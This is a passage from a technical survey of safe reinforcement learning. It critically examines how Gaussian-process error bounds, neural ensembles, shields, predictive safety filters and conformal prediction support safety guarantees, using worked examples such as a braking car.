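### What is lost and what carries over

The safety theorems of ActSafe and SOOPER would apply to a well-calibrated ensemble without a new proof, while SBSRL would still need a sampled model close to f. Curi and colleagues point out that calibration concerns only one-step predictions, which are much easier to check than predictions of whole trajectories.

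But calibration alone would not make the existing code safe. ActSafe and SOOPER would also need a λ large enough for the actual band, and all three programs would have to solve their planning problems accurately. SOOPER and SBSRL also use networks to predict future costs, and the errors in those predictions add to those of the dynamics model.

| Part of the argument | In the theorems | In the ensemble versions | Carries over? |
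|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound B | The engineer knows it in advance | No counterpart | No |
| Multiplier β | A formula gives it from B, δ and the information gain | Absorbed into a tuned λ, or absent | No |
| Number of sampled models (SBSRL) | Large enough that one is probably close to f | Five networks | No |
| Optimisation | Exact | Approximate, with learned predictions | No |
| Cost function | Known | Learned from data in SOOPER and SBSRL | No |
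| Structure of the algorithm | Caution about costs, exploration where the model is uncertain | The same | Yes |
| Fallback (SOOPER) | The prior takes over when incurred plus predicted cost reaches the budget | The same rule, with learned predictions | Yes |
| Safety theorem | Expected cost stays within the budget with high probability | Holds only if the ensemble is well-calibrated and the other steps are accurate | Conditionally |

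## Hybrids that keep a kernel bound and add neural networks

When ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL switch from a GP to an ensemble, they lose the norm bound and the multiplier that the safety argument needs. Other methods still compute the error bar with a kernel and use a neural network to supply a GP's inputs, define its kernel, or propose actions that the method can reject using a GP model.

### Features from a network

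The last layer of a typical regression network is linear. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of n numbers, the features φ(x), and the last layer computes the weighted sum wᵀφ(x). If we freeze the earlier layers and treat only w as uncertain, with prior standard deviation s for each weight, we get a GP with the kernel

k(x, x′) = s² φ(x)ᵀφ(x′)

This model is called a Bayesian last layer. Deep kernel learning is similar, but feeds the features into a standard kernel such as the squared exponential.

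If the features are fixed before the data arrive, the GP theorem applies without any change. It requires that f(x) = w*ᵀφ(x) for some weights w* of length at most sB. The computation is cheap, because the matrix to invert has only n rows. The log-determinant also grows slowly. If k(x, x) is at most 1, it cannot exceed

n ln(1 + t/(nλ))

With 32 features and λ = 0.01, this limit is 258 after a thousand measurements and 479 after a million. For B = 10, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β rises only from 26 to 32 over that range. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs, so β would be the same for the 45 inputs of the SBSRL race car as for six. It does assume that 32 features can represent f exactly, and the difficulty is now in meeting that assumption.

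Practitioners usually train the features on the same data they use to compute the error bar. The proof then fails, as it does for ensembles, because the trained features depend on the noise in that data.

In an extreme case, the true function is zero everywhere, and each reading is 0.1 too high or too low with equal chance. A large network can learn a single feature that equals 1 wherever the reading was too high and −1 wherever it was too low. With s = 1 and λ = 0.01, regression on this feature gives a weight of about 0.1, so the model reproduces the noise. After 100 readings at different inputs, the model's standard deviation at each of those inputs is 0.01. Its error of 0.1 is therefore ten standard deviations, while the theorem's formula with B = 1 gives β = 5.3. After 1,000 readings, the error is 32 standard deviations and β is only 5.6.

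The function f is zero, so its norm is 0 and it meets the norm assumption. The band fails only because the feature came from the readings. If the engineer had chosen the same feature before taking the readings, the noise would mostly have cancelled, and the typical error would have been about one standard deviation.

Trained features can also make the error bars wrong even without noise. A network trained only on dry tracks may learn features that don't depend on wetness. The GP then makes the same prediction for a wet track as for a dry one, with the same narrow error bar. No value of B fixes this, because no weighted sum of these features can represent the difference.

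Splitting the data solves the noise problem. The engineer trains the features on one set of measurements, freezes them, and computes the band from new measurements only. This leaves fewer measurements for each step, and it doesn't show that the frozen features can represent f.

Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, place a GP on a network's output instead of its features. The network predicts the safety cost a robot will accumulate from a given state and action, and the GP models how this prediction changes from one step to the next. They apply Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound, assuming a known norm bound and sub-Gaussian measurement errors. Each measurement is the difference between two outputs of a network that is still learning. Its error comes from incomplete training, so there is no reason to expect it to average to zero.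 Fan and Li also refit the kernel to the data after every iteration. Their method greatly reduced falls in a locomotion task, but the theorem doesn't explain this result.

### Features from earlier tasks

Meta-learning trains the features on data from other systems. For example, an engineer with driving records from many other cars can train the features on those, then freeze them before the new car takes its first reading. The new car's noise can't have influenced the features, so the betting argument works again.

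*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) proves a bound of this kind. Its model is linear in the learned features and updates its weights as new data arrive. With high probability, the confidence sets contain the true weights throughout learning, under two main assumptions about the earlier training:

- **Capacity:** the model can fit the new system's true dynamics with some choice of weights.
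- **Calibrated prior:** the range of weights learned from earlier systems is wide enough to include the new system's weights with high probability.

With the calibrated prior, B becomes the distance between the true weights and the prior mean, measured in prior standard deviations. Suppose the earlier cars had an average weight of 3.0 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the new car's weight is 3.5, B must be at least 2.5. With a prior centred on zero and the same standard deviation, B would have to be at least 17.5. Good earlier data can therefore narrow the band considerably. With 32 features, though, B must be about 5.7 even if each weight is only one standard deviation from its mean.

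*Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (2023) makes the same two assumptions and compares them to the smoothness and correct-kernel assumptions of an ordinary GP. It suggests using a wide prior to make the calibration assumption hold, though this makes the method more cautious. It also recommends computing β from the theorem instead of trusting the model's output intervals, which are uncalibrated.

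The prior can be tested, unlike a norm bound chosen by hand. If the engineer has enough data from each earlier car to determine that car's weights, they can leave some cars out of the training and count how often the prior covers them. As with repeated learning runs, the prior must cover 59 such cars without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it fails for at most 5% of cars. The new car must also come from the same population, which data from earlier cars cannot establish. Capacity is harder to test because a good fit on recorded drives is weak evidence of a good fit in situations that no car has encountered.

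An engineer can also estimate the kernel from earlier tasks. In 2022, Kassraie, Rothfuss and Krause proved that the resulting confidence bands are valid if the true kernel is a combination of known base kernels, so the engineer has to supply a list that includes the right ones.

### Neural tangent kernels

The neural tangent kernel of a very wide network stays almost constant during training, so its features need no training. These features are the gradients g(x) of the network's output at x with respect to its weights, scaled for the width. Training the network is almost the same as linear regression on g(x), and the random starting weights determine g before the first measurement.

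NeuralUCB, an algorithm that Zhou, Li and Gu introduced in 2020, uses this fact to choose actions in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's reward. Apart from notation, bounds of this kind have the form

|f(x) − f̂ₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) + e

σₜ²(x) = λ g(x)ᵀ (λI + Σᵢ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ g(x)

Here f̂ₜ is the trained network, and σₜ is the standard deviation of a GP with the tangent kernel. The term e covers the difference between the real network and linear regression, and vanishes as the width grows. The multiplier βₜ again contains a bound on the norm of f, now under the tangent kernel.

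The theory requires networks far wider than those used in practice, which usually have hundreds or thousands of units per layer. One step in the analysis of NeuralUCB needs a width proportional to the fourth power of the number of inputs the learner will ever consider. For 1,000 inputs, that is 10¹² units per layer, before counting other factors.

The size of the matrix in the formula for σₜ is also a problem, since it has a row and a column for every weight. A modest network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units has 67,841 weights, so the matrix has 4.6 billion entries. Programmers often keep only the diagonal, but the theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

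The band also shrinks slowly. Kassraie and Krause showed in 2022 that, for networks with ReLU units and d-dimensional inputs scaled to length 1, the information gain γ grows at most on the order of T^((d−1)/d), up to logarithmic factors. This is the rate of a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 on the surface of a sphere, which has d − 1 dimensions. The tangent kernel therefore describes very rough functions. For a car with six inputs, the exponent is 5/6. The standard argument guarantees that the average error bar shrinks only if γ grows more slowly than √T, and this bound is too weak to show that it does for any d ≥ 2.

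An engineer can check how close a network is to the wide limit by comparing its gradients before and after training. The norm bound is no easier to know. The theorem also requires the network's features to stay the same during training, but practical networks perform well largely because their features adapt to the data.

### A Gaussian process that vetoes a neural policy

A hybrid can also use a neural network only to propose actions and compute the error bars with a GP alone. For each action the neural policy proposes, a GP model of the dynamics checks whether the system could still return to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, a simple backup controller acts instead. In this arrangement, called a shield, safety depends on the GP and the backup controller, however bad the neural policy is.

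Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, assume that the engineer supplies a linear backup controller and an invariant set. Under the backup controller, the system never leaves this set, whatever the disturbances. One GP per state coordinate predicts how that coordinate changes in a step. Before every action, the algorithm does the following:

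1. It predicts the state after the proposed action, and then the states over the next N steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is a normal distribution.
2. It surrounds each predicted mean with an ellipsoid that extends z standard deviations.
3. If every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set, it runs the proposed action. Otherwise it runs the backup controller's action.

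For the car, the backup controller could just brake. The shield allows a proposed action if the car could still stop before reaching the tyres. SOOPER also switches to a cautious policy, but its fallback rule tracks expected cost, while the shield checks every predicted state.

The argument for long-term safety resembles SafeMPC's. The system starts in the invariant set, and whenever a check fails, the backup controller takes the way back that the last successful check found. If each check is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance of any violation in T steps is at most Tε. With ε = 0.0001, this guarantees 98% safety over 200 steps and 90% over 1,000. (Goodall and Belardinelli's results table gives ε as 0.00001, but the bounds it lists match 0.0001.)

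Goodall and Belardinelli's main theorem is that the check is reliable under three further conditions. The dynamics and the backup controller must be Lipschitz continuous, the GPs must be well-calibrated, and the true distributions of future states must be close enough to normal that their higher moments, such as skewness, are negligible.

The theorem's calibration condition requires the prediction error to be within some multiple β of the predicted uncertainty. Goodall and Belardinelli justify this with the usual norm bound, but the algorithm never computes β, which makes the condition less useful. It instead takes z from the normal distribution, with a default of 3.82, so a function that requires β = 17 can leave the ellipsoids. The algorithm also refits the kernel to the data during learning, which causes the same problem as training features on that data.

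Even if the predictions are normal, the ellipsoids are too small for the proof, which requires each to contain at least 1 − ε of the probability. A z near 3.8 roughly achieves this for a single coordinate, but a four-dimensional normal variable falls outside a 3.82-standard-deviation ellipsoid about 0.56% of the time, 56 times the permitted 0.01%. Meeting the limit would require a z of 4.85. With eleven coordinates, as in the largest task in the experiments, the variable falls outside about 20% of the time at z = 3.82. The stated bound therefore doesn't follow, though the shield may be much safer than these figures suggest, because the chance of crossing one particular flat boundary is still small.

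Like ActSafe's code, the prediction treats the model's error at each step as independent of earlier errors, so it can underestimate errors that add up in one direction.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the assumption about higher moments by checking the skewness and kurtosis of 5,000 samples from the trained models. On the cart with a pole, 3 of the 22 reported time steps failed the test. On the first obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 failed, including every step from the twelfth onwards. They consider the distributions broadly normal, and the measured skewness was small. But the guarantee depends on events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 5,000 samples will usually contain none of them.

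The measured results are better than one might expect from this analysis. The table shows the average return and the share of safe episodes at the end of training, over five seeds. DMPS is a shield with access to the exact dynamics, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian limit only the expected cost.

| Task | GP shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
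| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Obstacle in the direct path | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

At the end of training, the shield had no violations on any of the ten tasks, but safe exploration has to be safe from the first action. The learner starts with data from random actions, and it violated constraints early in training, while its GPs were poorly calibrated. The guarantee holds only once the GPs are calibrated, and the algorithm has no test for when that happens.

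Because the hopping robot's backup controller was weak, the shield overrode the neural policy at every step, so the score of 1,000 is just the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The invariant set was tiny, and Goodall and Belardinelli verified it with 256 simulated runs per candidate size rather than with a proof. Even if all 256 runs succeed, the failure probability could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

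Checking by formula is faster than checking by simulation. With ε = 0.0001, a sampling method would need about 46,000 simulated trajectories per action for 99% confidence. On the cart, looking 20 steps ahead took 1.7 seconds with the formula and 36 seconds with only 5,000 samples. GPs still require a lot of computation for systems with more than about 20 state coordinates. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest deep kernel learning as a remedy, but that would make the shield depend on trained features.

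In a follow-up paper, *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli learn the backup controller instead of requiring a ready-made one. Their strongest guarantees are for problems with finitely many states, where a program can estimate the transition probabilities from recorded data. They also outline a version with a neural model of the environment. This version reduced violations in tests, but its guarantee depends on the neural model being correctly calibrated.

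### Safety filters with an ensemble

A predictive safety filter does a similar job to the shield, but it picks the safe action closest to the neural policy's proposal. Like SafeMPC, it treats an action as safe only if the action begins a multi-step plan that satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set. Most of these filters use physics models or GPs.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use an ensemble instead. Their filter, UPSi, may plan only through states and actions where the ensemble is certain. For a single state coordinate, with merged noise variance σ̄² and disagreement s, this means

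σ̄² / (σ̄² + s²) ≥ ξ

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and ξ = 0.9, the disagreement can be at most 0.033 metres. The five predictions of the car's stopping gap would fail, because they had a disagreement of 0.23 metres, about seven times that limit.

Inside the certain region, UPSi predicts a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain every state the system could reach. In one dimension, an interval of half-width l becomes one of half-width

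|F| l + qσ̄ + e

where F is the slope of the predicted dynamics under feedback, q is the largest possible noise in standard deviations, and e covers the curvature of the dynamics and changes in the noise level. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these sets contain all reachable states. SafeMPC, which uses a GP, has a similar formula, but it includes βσ to cover the model's error. UPSi's formula has no such term. The disagreement determines where the filter may plan, but adds nothing to the width of the sets.

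The theorem leaves out the model's error because it assumes there is none. Where the model is treated as certain, the ensemble's average prediction must equal the true average next state, and its noise estimates must not be too small. The engineer must also know the Lipschitz constants and the noise bound. The proof shows that an accurate model's uncertainty spreads no faster than the formula allows, but it doesn't show that the ensemble is accurate. If all the networks share an error, it could add up from step to step without showing up in their disagreement.

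Frauenknecht and colleagues also prove that the filter always finds a plan and that the system therefore always satisfies its constraints. The proof assumes seven conditions, including a safe initial controller and a certain region that never shrinks as data accumulate.

The predicted sets were tested on a simulated cart and pole. The ensemble had trained on 30,000 rollouts, and the program was given the true constants. All 100,000 trajectories simulated from one starting state stayed inside the sets. This supports the formula when the model is accurate, but doesn't test whether low disagreement among the ensemble's members guarantees accuracy.

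The complete filter, which they tested on a pendulum, a cart and a drone in simulation, differs from the one in the theorems:

| | In the theorems | In the tested filter |
|---|---|---|
| Noise region | Contains all possible noise | Contains 70% (pendulum), 95% (cart) or 40% (drone) of the predicted noise |
| Curvature and changing noise | Covered by e | Ignored |
| Certainty | Required throughout each predicted set | Required only at its centre |
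| Constraints | Strict | Violations allowed at a high penalty |
| If the filter finds no plan | Cannot happen | It follows the old plan, then runs the neural policy's action unfiltered |

Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications "break the formal guarantees", so the evidence for UPSi's safety is purely experimental. Over eight seeds, UPSi had substantially fewer violations than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble filter without a certainty constraint, and the learner performed about as well as it did without a filter. On the cart, UPSi failed to find a plan in 0.75% of training steps, compared with 7.15% for XMPSC.

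Some ensemble filters don't use disagreement between the networks. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, and limits how fast h may fall in one step. Its safety margin is a multiple of the networks' average predicted noise. In the stopping-gap example, that noise is 0.1 metres, and the margin would be the same if the networks agreed perfectly.

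CAPSULE also subtracts this margin from every coordinate of the predicted state, which is cautious only if lower values are more dangerous. If the tyres are ahead of the car, the subtraction moves the car's predicted position away from them and makes the action look safer. CAPSULE still had significantly fewer violations than existing methods, after offline training on data that Narava and colleagues expect to cover the state space well.

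UPSi's more conservative filtering takes a lot of computation. It could filter up to 25 actions per second on the pendulum, but took 10 to 26 seconds per action on the drone, which has twelve state coordinates.

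## Hybrids that calibrate neural error bars on data

UPSi's theorem assumes that an ensemble is accurate wherever its members agree. An engineer can check this assumption by holding back some measurements and comparing the ensemble's errors on them with its error bars. If the error bars are too narrow, the engineer can widen them to fit. This requires no kernel or norm bound, but the held-back measurements have to resemble the situations the learner will meet next.

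### Recalibration

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) presents a method for correcting a model's probabilities after training. Suppose a model sets a level for each of 100 stopping gaps and predicts a 95% chance that the gap falls below it. If only 80 of the gaps fall below their levels, the method relabels these as 80% levels and finds higher ones to serve as the 95% levels. It fits a rising curve to such comparisons between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and uses the curve to correct every probability.

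Kuleshov and colleagues measured calibration error on eight data sets by summing the squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies. Deep ensembles had errors between 0.027 and 0.242. Recalibrating another type of network reduced its errors from 0.043–0.205 to 0.015–0.065. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) then applied recalibration to learned dynamics models. On a simulated running robot, the recalibrated learner needed half as many samples as the leading method. This is evidence that better error bars help a learner plan, but the experiment had no safety constraint.

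*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same constant. The best constant is the root mean square of the errors after each is divided by its predicted standard deviation. If errors are typically three times the predicted standard deviation, every error bar becomes three times as wide. This worked about as well as more complicated corrections.

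But correct frequencies overall are weak evidence of how large the error is at any one input. Levi and colleagues prove this with an extreme example. The outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and the model centres every prediction on zero but draws the width at random, regardless of the input. If the predictions have a particular heavy-tailed shape, their probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly, even though the error bars carry no information about the errors.

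Levi and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, in which the mean squared error must equal σ² among all inputs with the same predicted σ. This standard still averages over those inputs. Suppose σ is 0.1 metres both on open track and beside the tyres, with the same number of measurements in each place. Typical errors of 0.02 metres on open track and 0.14 metres beside the tyres would meet the standard, because their mean square is 0.01.

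Scaling by a constant also cannot fix error bars that are narrow where they should be wide. In the wet-track example with weight decay, the disagreement is zero on wet tracks, so multiplying it by any constant leaves it at zero.

### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration is only sure to give the right frequencies with enough data. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any number of measurements. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for an ensemble with average prediction μ*(x) and disagreement s(x):

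1. Train the ensemble on part of the data and freeze it.
2. For each of n held-out measurements, compute the score |yᵢ − μ*(xᵢ)| / s(xᵢ), which is the error measured in units of disagreement.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α and sort the scores. Let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. At a new input x, use the interval μ*(x) ± q s(x).

With 99 held-out scores and a 95% target, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest score becomes the multiplier. Suppose it is 3.4. The five predictions of the car's stopping gap at 4 m/s averaged 0.5 metres, with a disagreement of 0.23 metres, so the interval runs from −0.28 to 1.28 metres, which includes a collision. With a fixed multiplier of 2, it would run from 0.04 to 0.96 metres and the speed would have looked safe.

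The proof is a counting argument. Add the new measurement's score to the 99 others. If all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. In general,

P[ yₙ₊₁ lies in the interval at xₙ₊₁ ] ≥ 1 − α

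This argument assumes nothing about the network, the function f or the shape of the noise. The guarantee still holds if disagreement predicts the error poorly, but the scores are then more spread out and the intervals wider than necessary.

The probability is an average over possible sets of held-out measurements, but an engineer has only one set. A multiplier computed from 99 scores has about a 2.5% chance of covering fewer than 90% of new outcomes.

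The other average is over inputs, so all the misses may again be beside the tyres. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that fixing this requires further assumptions. If the inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals of infinite average length. For the braking car, the limit on the slope was the further assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still describes the limits on such guarantees as fundamental.

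### Why exploration breaks the guarantee

A learner that explores uses its past data to choose its next inputs, so old and new measurements are not exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. The distribution of inputs depends on earlier data, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, a car that is exploring drives in different places, but its dynamics don't change.

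Suppose 4% of the calibration measurements come from beside the tyres, and the intervals miss all of these and no others. Coverage is 96%, which meets a 95% target. If an improved policy takes a shorter route and spends half its time beside the tyres, coverage falls to 50%. Such a shift is likely during exploration, because exploring means visiting places with little data.

A drive also consists of many steps, and the intervals have to be right at every one. The simplest approach is a union bound, which adds up the miss rates of the separate steps. For 100 steps and a total risk of 5%, each step may miss with probability α = 0.05%. The rank k must not exceed the number of calibration points n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1 = 1,999. With exactly 1,999 points, the multiplier is the largest score, so a single outlier determines the width of every interval. The points should come from separate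 drives, because steps from the same drive resemble one another.

An engineer can reduce this number by giving each drive one score, the largest among its steps. For a 5% risk per drive, 19 calibration drives are enough. But the guarantee covers just one new drive under the same policy. To keep the total risk at 5% over 75 episodes, as many as SBSRL ran on the race car, the risk per episode could be only 0.067%, which requires 1,499 calibration drives. Whenever the policy changes, the old drives are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

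### Reweighting the calibration data

If the learner knows how its new policy differs from the old one, it can give more weight to the calibration measurements that the new policy makes more likely. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old and p_new are the probability densities of the input under the two policies. The new measurement also gets a weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely large score because the true score is unknown. The multiplier is the smallest score that has at least 95% of the total weight at or below it.

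Suppose the old policy spent 10% of its time beside the tyres, and 10 of the 99 calibration measurements come from there. If the new policy spends 50% of its time there, each of these 10 measurements has a weight of 5 and each of the others 0.56. For a new input beside the tyres, the infinite score has 4.8% of the total weight, so the multiplier is the largest of the 99 scores. If the new policy spends 60% of its time there, the share rises to 5.7% and the interval is infinite. An infinite interval indicates that the data are too sparse for the new policy. If the old policy never visited a place, the ratio is undefined.

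*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to data that a learner collects over many rounds. Its theorem holds for any joint density of the data, but computing the weights generally requires summing the density over every possible order of the measurements, and 20 measurements have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The paper also derives practical algorithms for use when the learner's rule for choosing inputs is known. These algorithms kept their coverage on simulated protein design and data selection tasks where standard methods lost it.

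That guarantee applies to a policy chosen without looking at the intervals. A learner that estimates the risk of many policies and picks the most rewarding one that appears safe will tend to pick one whose risk the data understate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, include the choice of policy in the calibration. They start from a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π, and combine them by limiting how much more likely any action can become:

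π_c(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), c π₀(a | x) )

For example, suppose the safe policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, while the optimised policy brakes with probability 0.2 and accelerates with probability 0.8. With c = 2, both terms are 0.2, so the combined policy chooses each action half the time. With c = 8, it equals the optimised policy, and with a very small c, it equals the safe policy.

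The algorithm raises c step by step from its safest value. At each step it estimates the expected loss from the reweighted data, assuming the largest possible loss for the next, unknown outcome. It stops before the estimate exceeds the permitted risk α. The theorem then limits the true expected loss to

α + max(α, L − α) ε

where L is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much c would change, in relative terms, if one calibration measurement were replaced. With L = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145.

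This method estimates the risk directly from outcomes under earlier policies, so it doesn't need an error bar on the dynamics. It does need policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities, because two different deterministic policies have no usable probability ratio. Long drives are also difficult because, if a whole drive counts as one action, the ratios of its steps multiply. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives about 13,800 for the drive.

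The exact weights again take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial version of a biomolecular design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraint, while the controlled versions stayed close to their chosen limits. Moderate limits, above 60%, slightly improved the final result by wasting fewer evaluations. Limits this high are acceptable here because a useless sequence only wastes an evaluation, but they would not be acceptable for crashes in a car.

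### Widening the error bar when the policy changes

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) consider a car with known dynamics driving near a pedestrian who reacts to it. A new driving policy changes how the pedestrian walks, so error bars from earlier drives no longer apply. They assume the car's and the pedestrian's motion are both Lipschitz continuous, which limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift when the car's actions change by a given amount. They add this maximum shift to the error bar.

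The next policy depends on the width of the error bar, and the width depends on how much the policy changes. Let r be the current radius around the pedestrian's predicted path, and q the radius that conformal prediction gives for the latest drives. The new radius r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|

where κ combines the pedestrian's sensitivity to the car with the planner's sensitivity to the radius. If q is at most r and κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

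r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a drone simulation, the initial radius was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius was about 1 metre.

The theorem guarantees that the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − α, and this guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration drives. The tests used α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. In the pedestrian simulation, the method kept coverage at the 90% target. When the program recalibrated after each update but left out the extra width, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes. Calibrating only once also gave coverage near zero. The drone test was less informative because every method, including those without a valid guarantee, avoided all collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

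The method requires the Lipschitz constants and an initial radius known to be safe, so it replaces the norm bound with assumptions similar to LoSBO's. Its guarantee also applies to each episode separately. If each episode has 1,000 drives, as in the pedestrian test, α = 0.1 would allow an average of 100 unsafe drives per episode.

Shifts that the learner does not cause, such as changes in traffic density, visibility or social norms, can also make the original calibration data misleading. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust form of conformal prediction for these shifts.

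### Limiting the rate of violations

Online conformal methods don't need exchangeable data because they adjust the error bar after each mistake. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, apply this idea to SafeOpt. Their algorithm, Safe-BOCP, keeps the GP but replaces the theoretical multiplier with one that depends on a running total A of past violations. After each test,

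A ← A + η (violation − α′)

Here the violation is 1 if the test was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment, and α′ is slightly below the permitted violation rate α. The multiplier is zero when A ≤ 0, rises with A, and is infinite when A ≥ 1. When it is infinite, the algorithm may test only its initial safe settings.

With 50 tests, α = 0.3, η = 2 and A starting at zero, α′ is about 0.276. The first violation raises A to 1.45, so the algorithm returns to its initial safe set for one test. Each safe test then lowers A by 0.55, and the multiplier falls to 1.6, then 0.45, then zero. Safe tests therefore make the algorithm less cautious, even if the true function hasn't become any safer.

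The theorem follows from this rule. Violations can't occur while A ≥ 1, so A can never rise much above 1, which limits the number of violations. With exact safety readings, the share of unsafe tests over the whole run is at most α for any function, any kernel and any way of choosing inputs. With noisy readings, the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the engineer knows how heavy the noise's tail can be. The algorithm then counts every reading below a positive margin as a violation. For 25 tests, δ = 0.1 and normal noise, this margin is about 2.6 noise standard deviations.

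Zhang and colleagues compared Safe-BOCP with SafeOpt on an artificial problem. SafeOpt caused no violations when it had the right kernel and a valid norm bound. With the wrong length scale, its violation rate was above 30% for much of the run, while Safe-BOCP stayed below its 30% limit throughout and found a slightly better setting.

However, α must be greater than zero. A limit of 30% over 50 tests permits 15 unsafe ones. This is reasonable for film recommendations, one of the applications Zhang and colleagues tested, where "unsafe" means that a user gives a film fewer than four stars. For the electrode settings that SafeOpt might choose for a patient, even one violation could cause a serious injury, which widening the error bars afterwards would not undo.

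### ReCORS: conformal reachability for learned dynamics

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use conformal prediction to verify a neural policy over many steps. Their method, ReCORS, trains a single network, not an ensemble, to predict the next state, and checks a policy as follows:

1. Run the policy from random starting states, and record how far the true state is from the predicted one after each number of steps t.
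2. Use conformal prediction to choose a radius for every t, so that a whole trajectory stays within these radii of its prediction with probability at least 1 − α.
3. For N new starting states, predict the trajectory, surround each predicted state with its radius, and check that none of these regions contains an unsafe state.

If a share v of the starting states passes, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the policy is safe for the whole horizon:

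( v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

The square root accounts for the limited number of starting states. Ma and colleagues used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, 1,000 calibration trajectories and 2,000 starting states for verification. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. With the same α and δ, more starting states could raise it to at most 85.5%.

The number of calibration trajectories limits the horizon. A union bound over 50 steps allows a miss rate of 0.2% at each step, so with 1,000 calibration trajectories, the radius at each step is the second-largest error. Beyond 100 steps, the radius would be infinite. Ma and colleagues also use a method that scores whole trajectories, with a separate weight for each step, but in most of their tests the two methods gave nearly the same results.

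ReCORS trains the policy to pass this check. Its training objective combines the reward with penalties for wide error bars and for predicted regions that come close to unsafe states. The horizon starts short and lengthens during training.

The seven test problems included a navigation task with 72 input dimensions. On the cart-pole problem, ReCORS verified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second). Some drones trained with other methods also had long verified horizons, but only because they had learned to stay almost still.

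The proof has a gap because the theorem assumes that the error bars cover the trajectory with probability 1 − α from every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction gives this coverage only on average over starting states. Subtracting α from the verified share, instead of multiplying by 1 − α, would avoid the assumption. With α = 0.1 and before applying the factor for δ, this would lower the result from 87.3% to 87% when 97% of starting states pass, and from 45% to 40% when 50% pass.

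For safe exploration, the larger problem is how ReCORS collects its data. It starts with random actions and then uses whatever policy it has learned so far, and neither has to be safe. Its guarantee applies to the finished policy. Unsafe actions do no harm in a simulator, but on a real car the engineer would have to run a policy many times to find out whether it is safe.

### Comparison with the Gaussian process bound

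The norm bound B lets a GP method provide error bars for untested inputs. Suppose the braking car has made 99 tests at speeds up to 2 m/s. Conformal prediction can give an interval that covers 95% of further tests at speeds drawn in the same way, but it doesn't guarantee coverage at 2.1 m/s. To calibrate there, the car would first have to drive at 2.1 m/s. A GP with a valid B has an error bar at 2.1 m/s after a single test at a lower speed, though it may be too wide to be useful.

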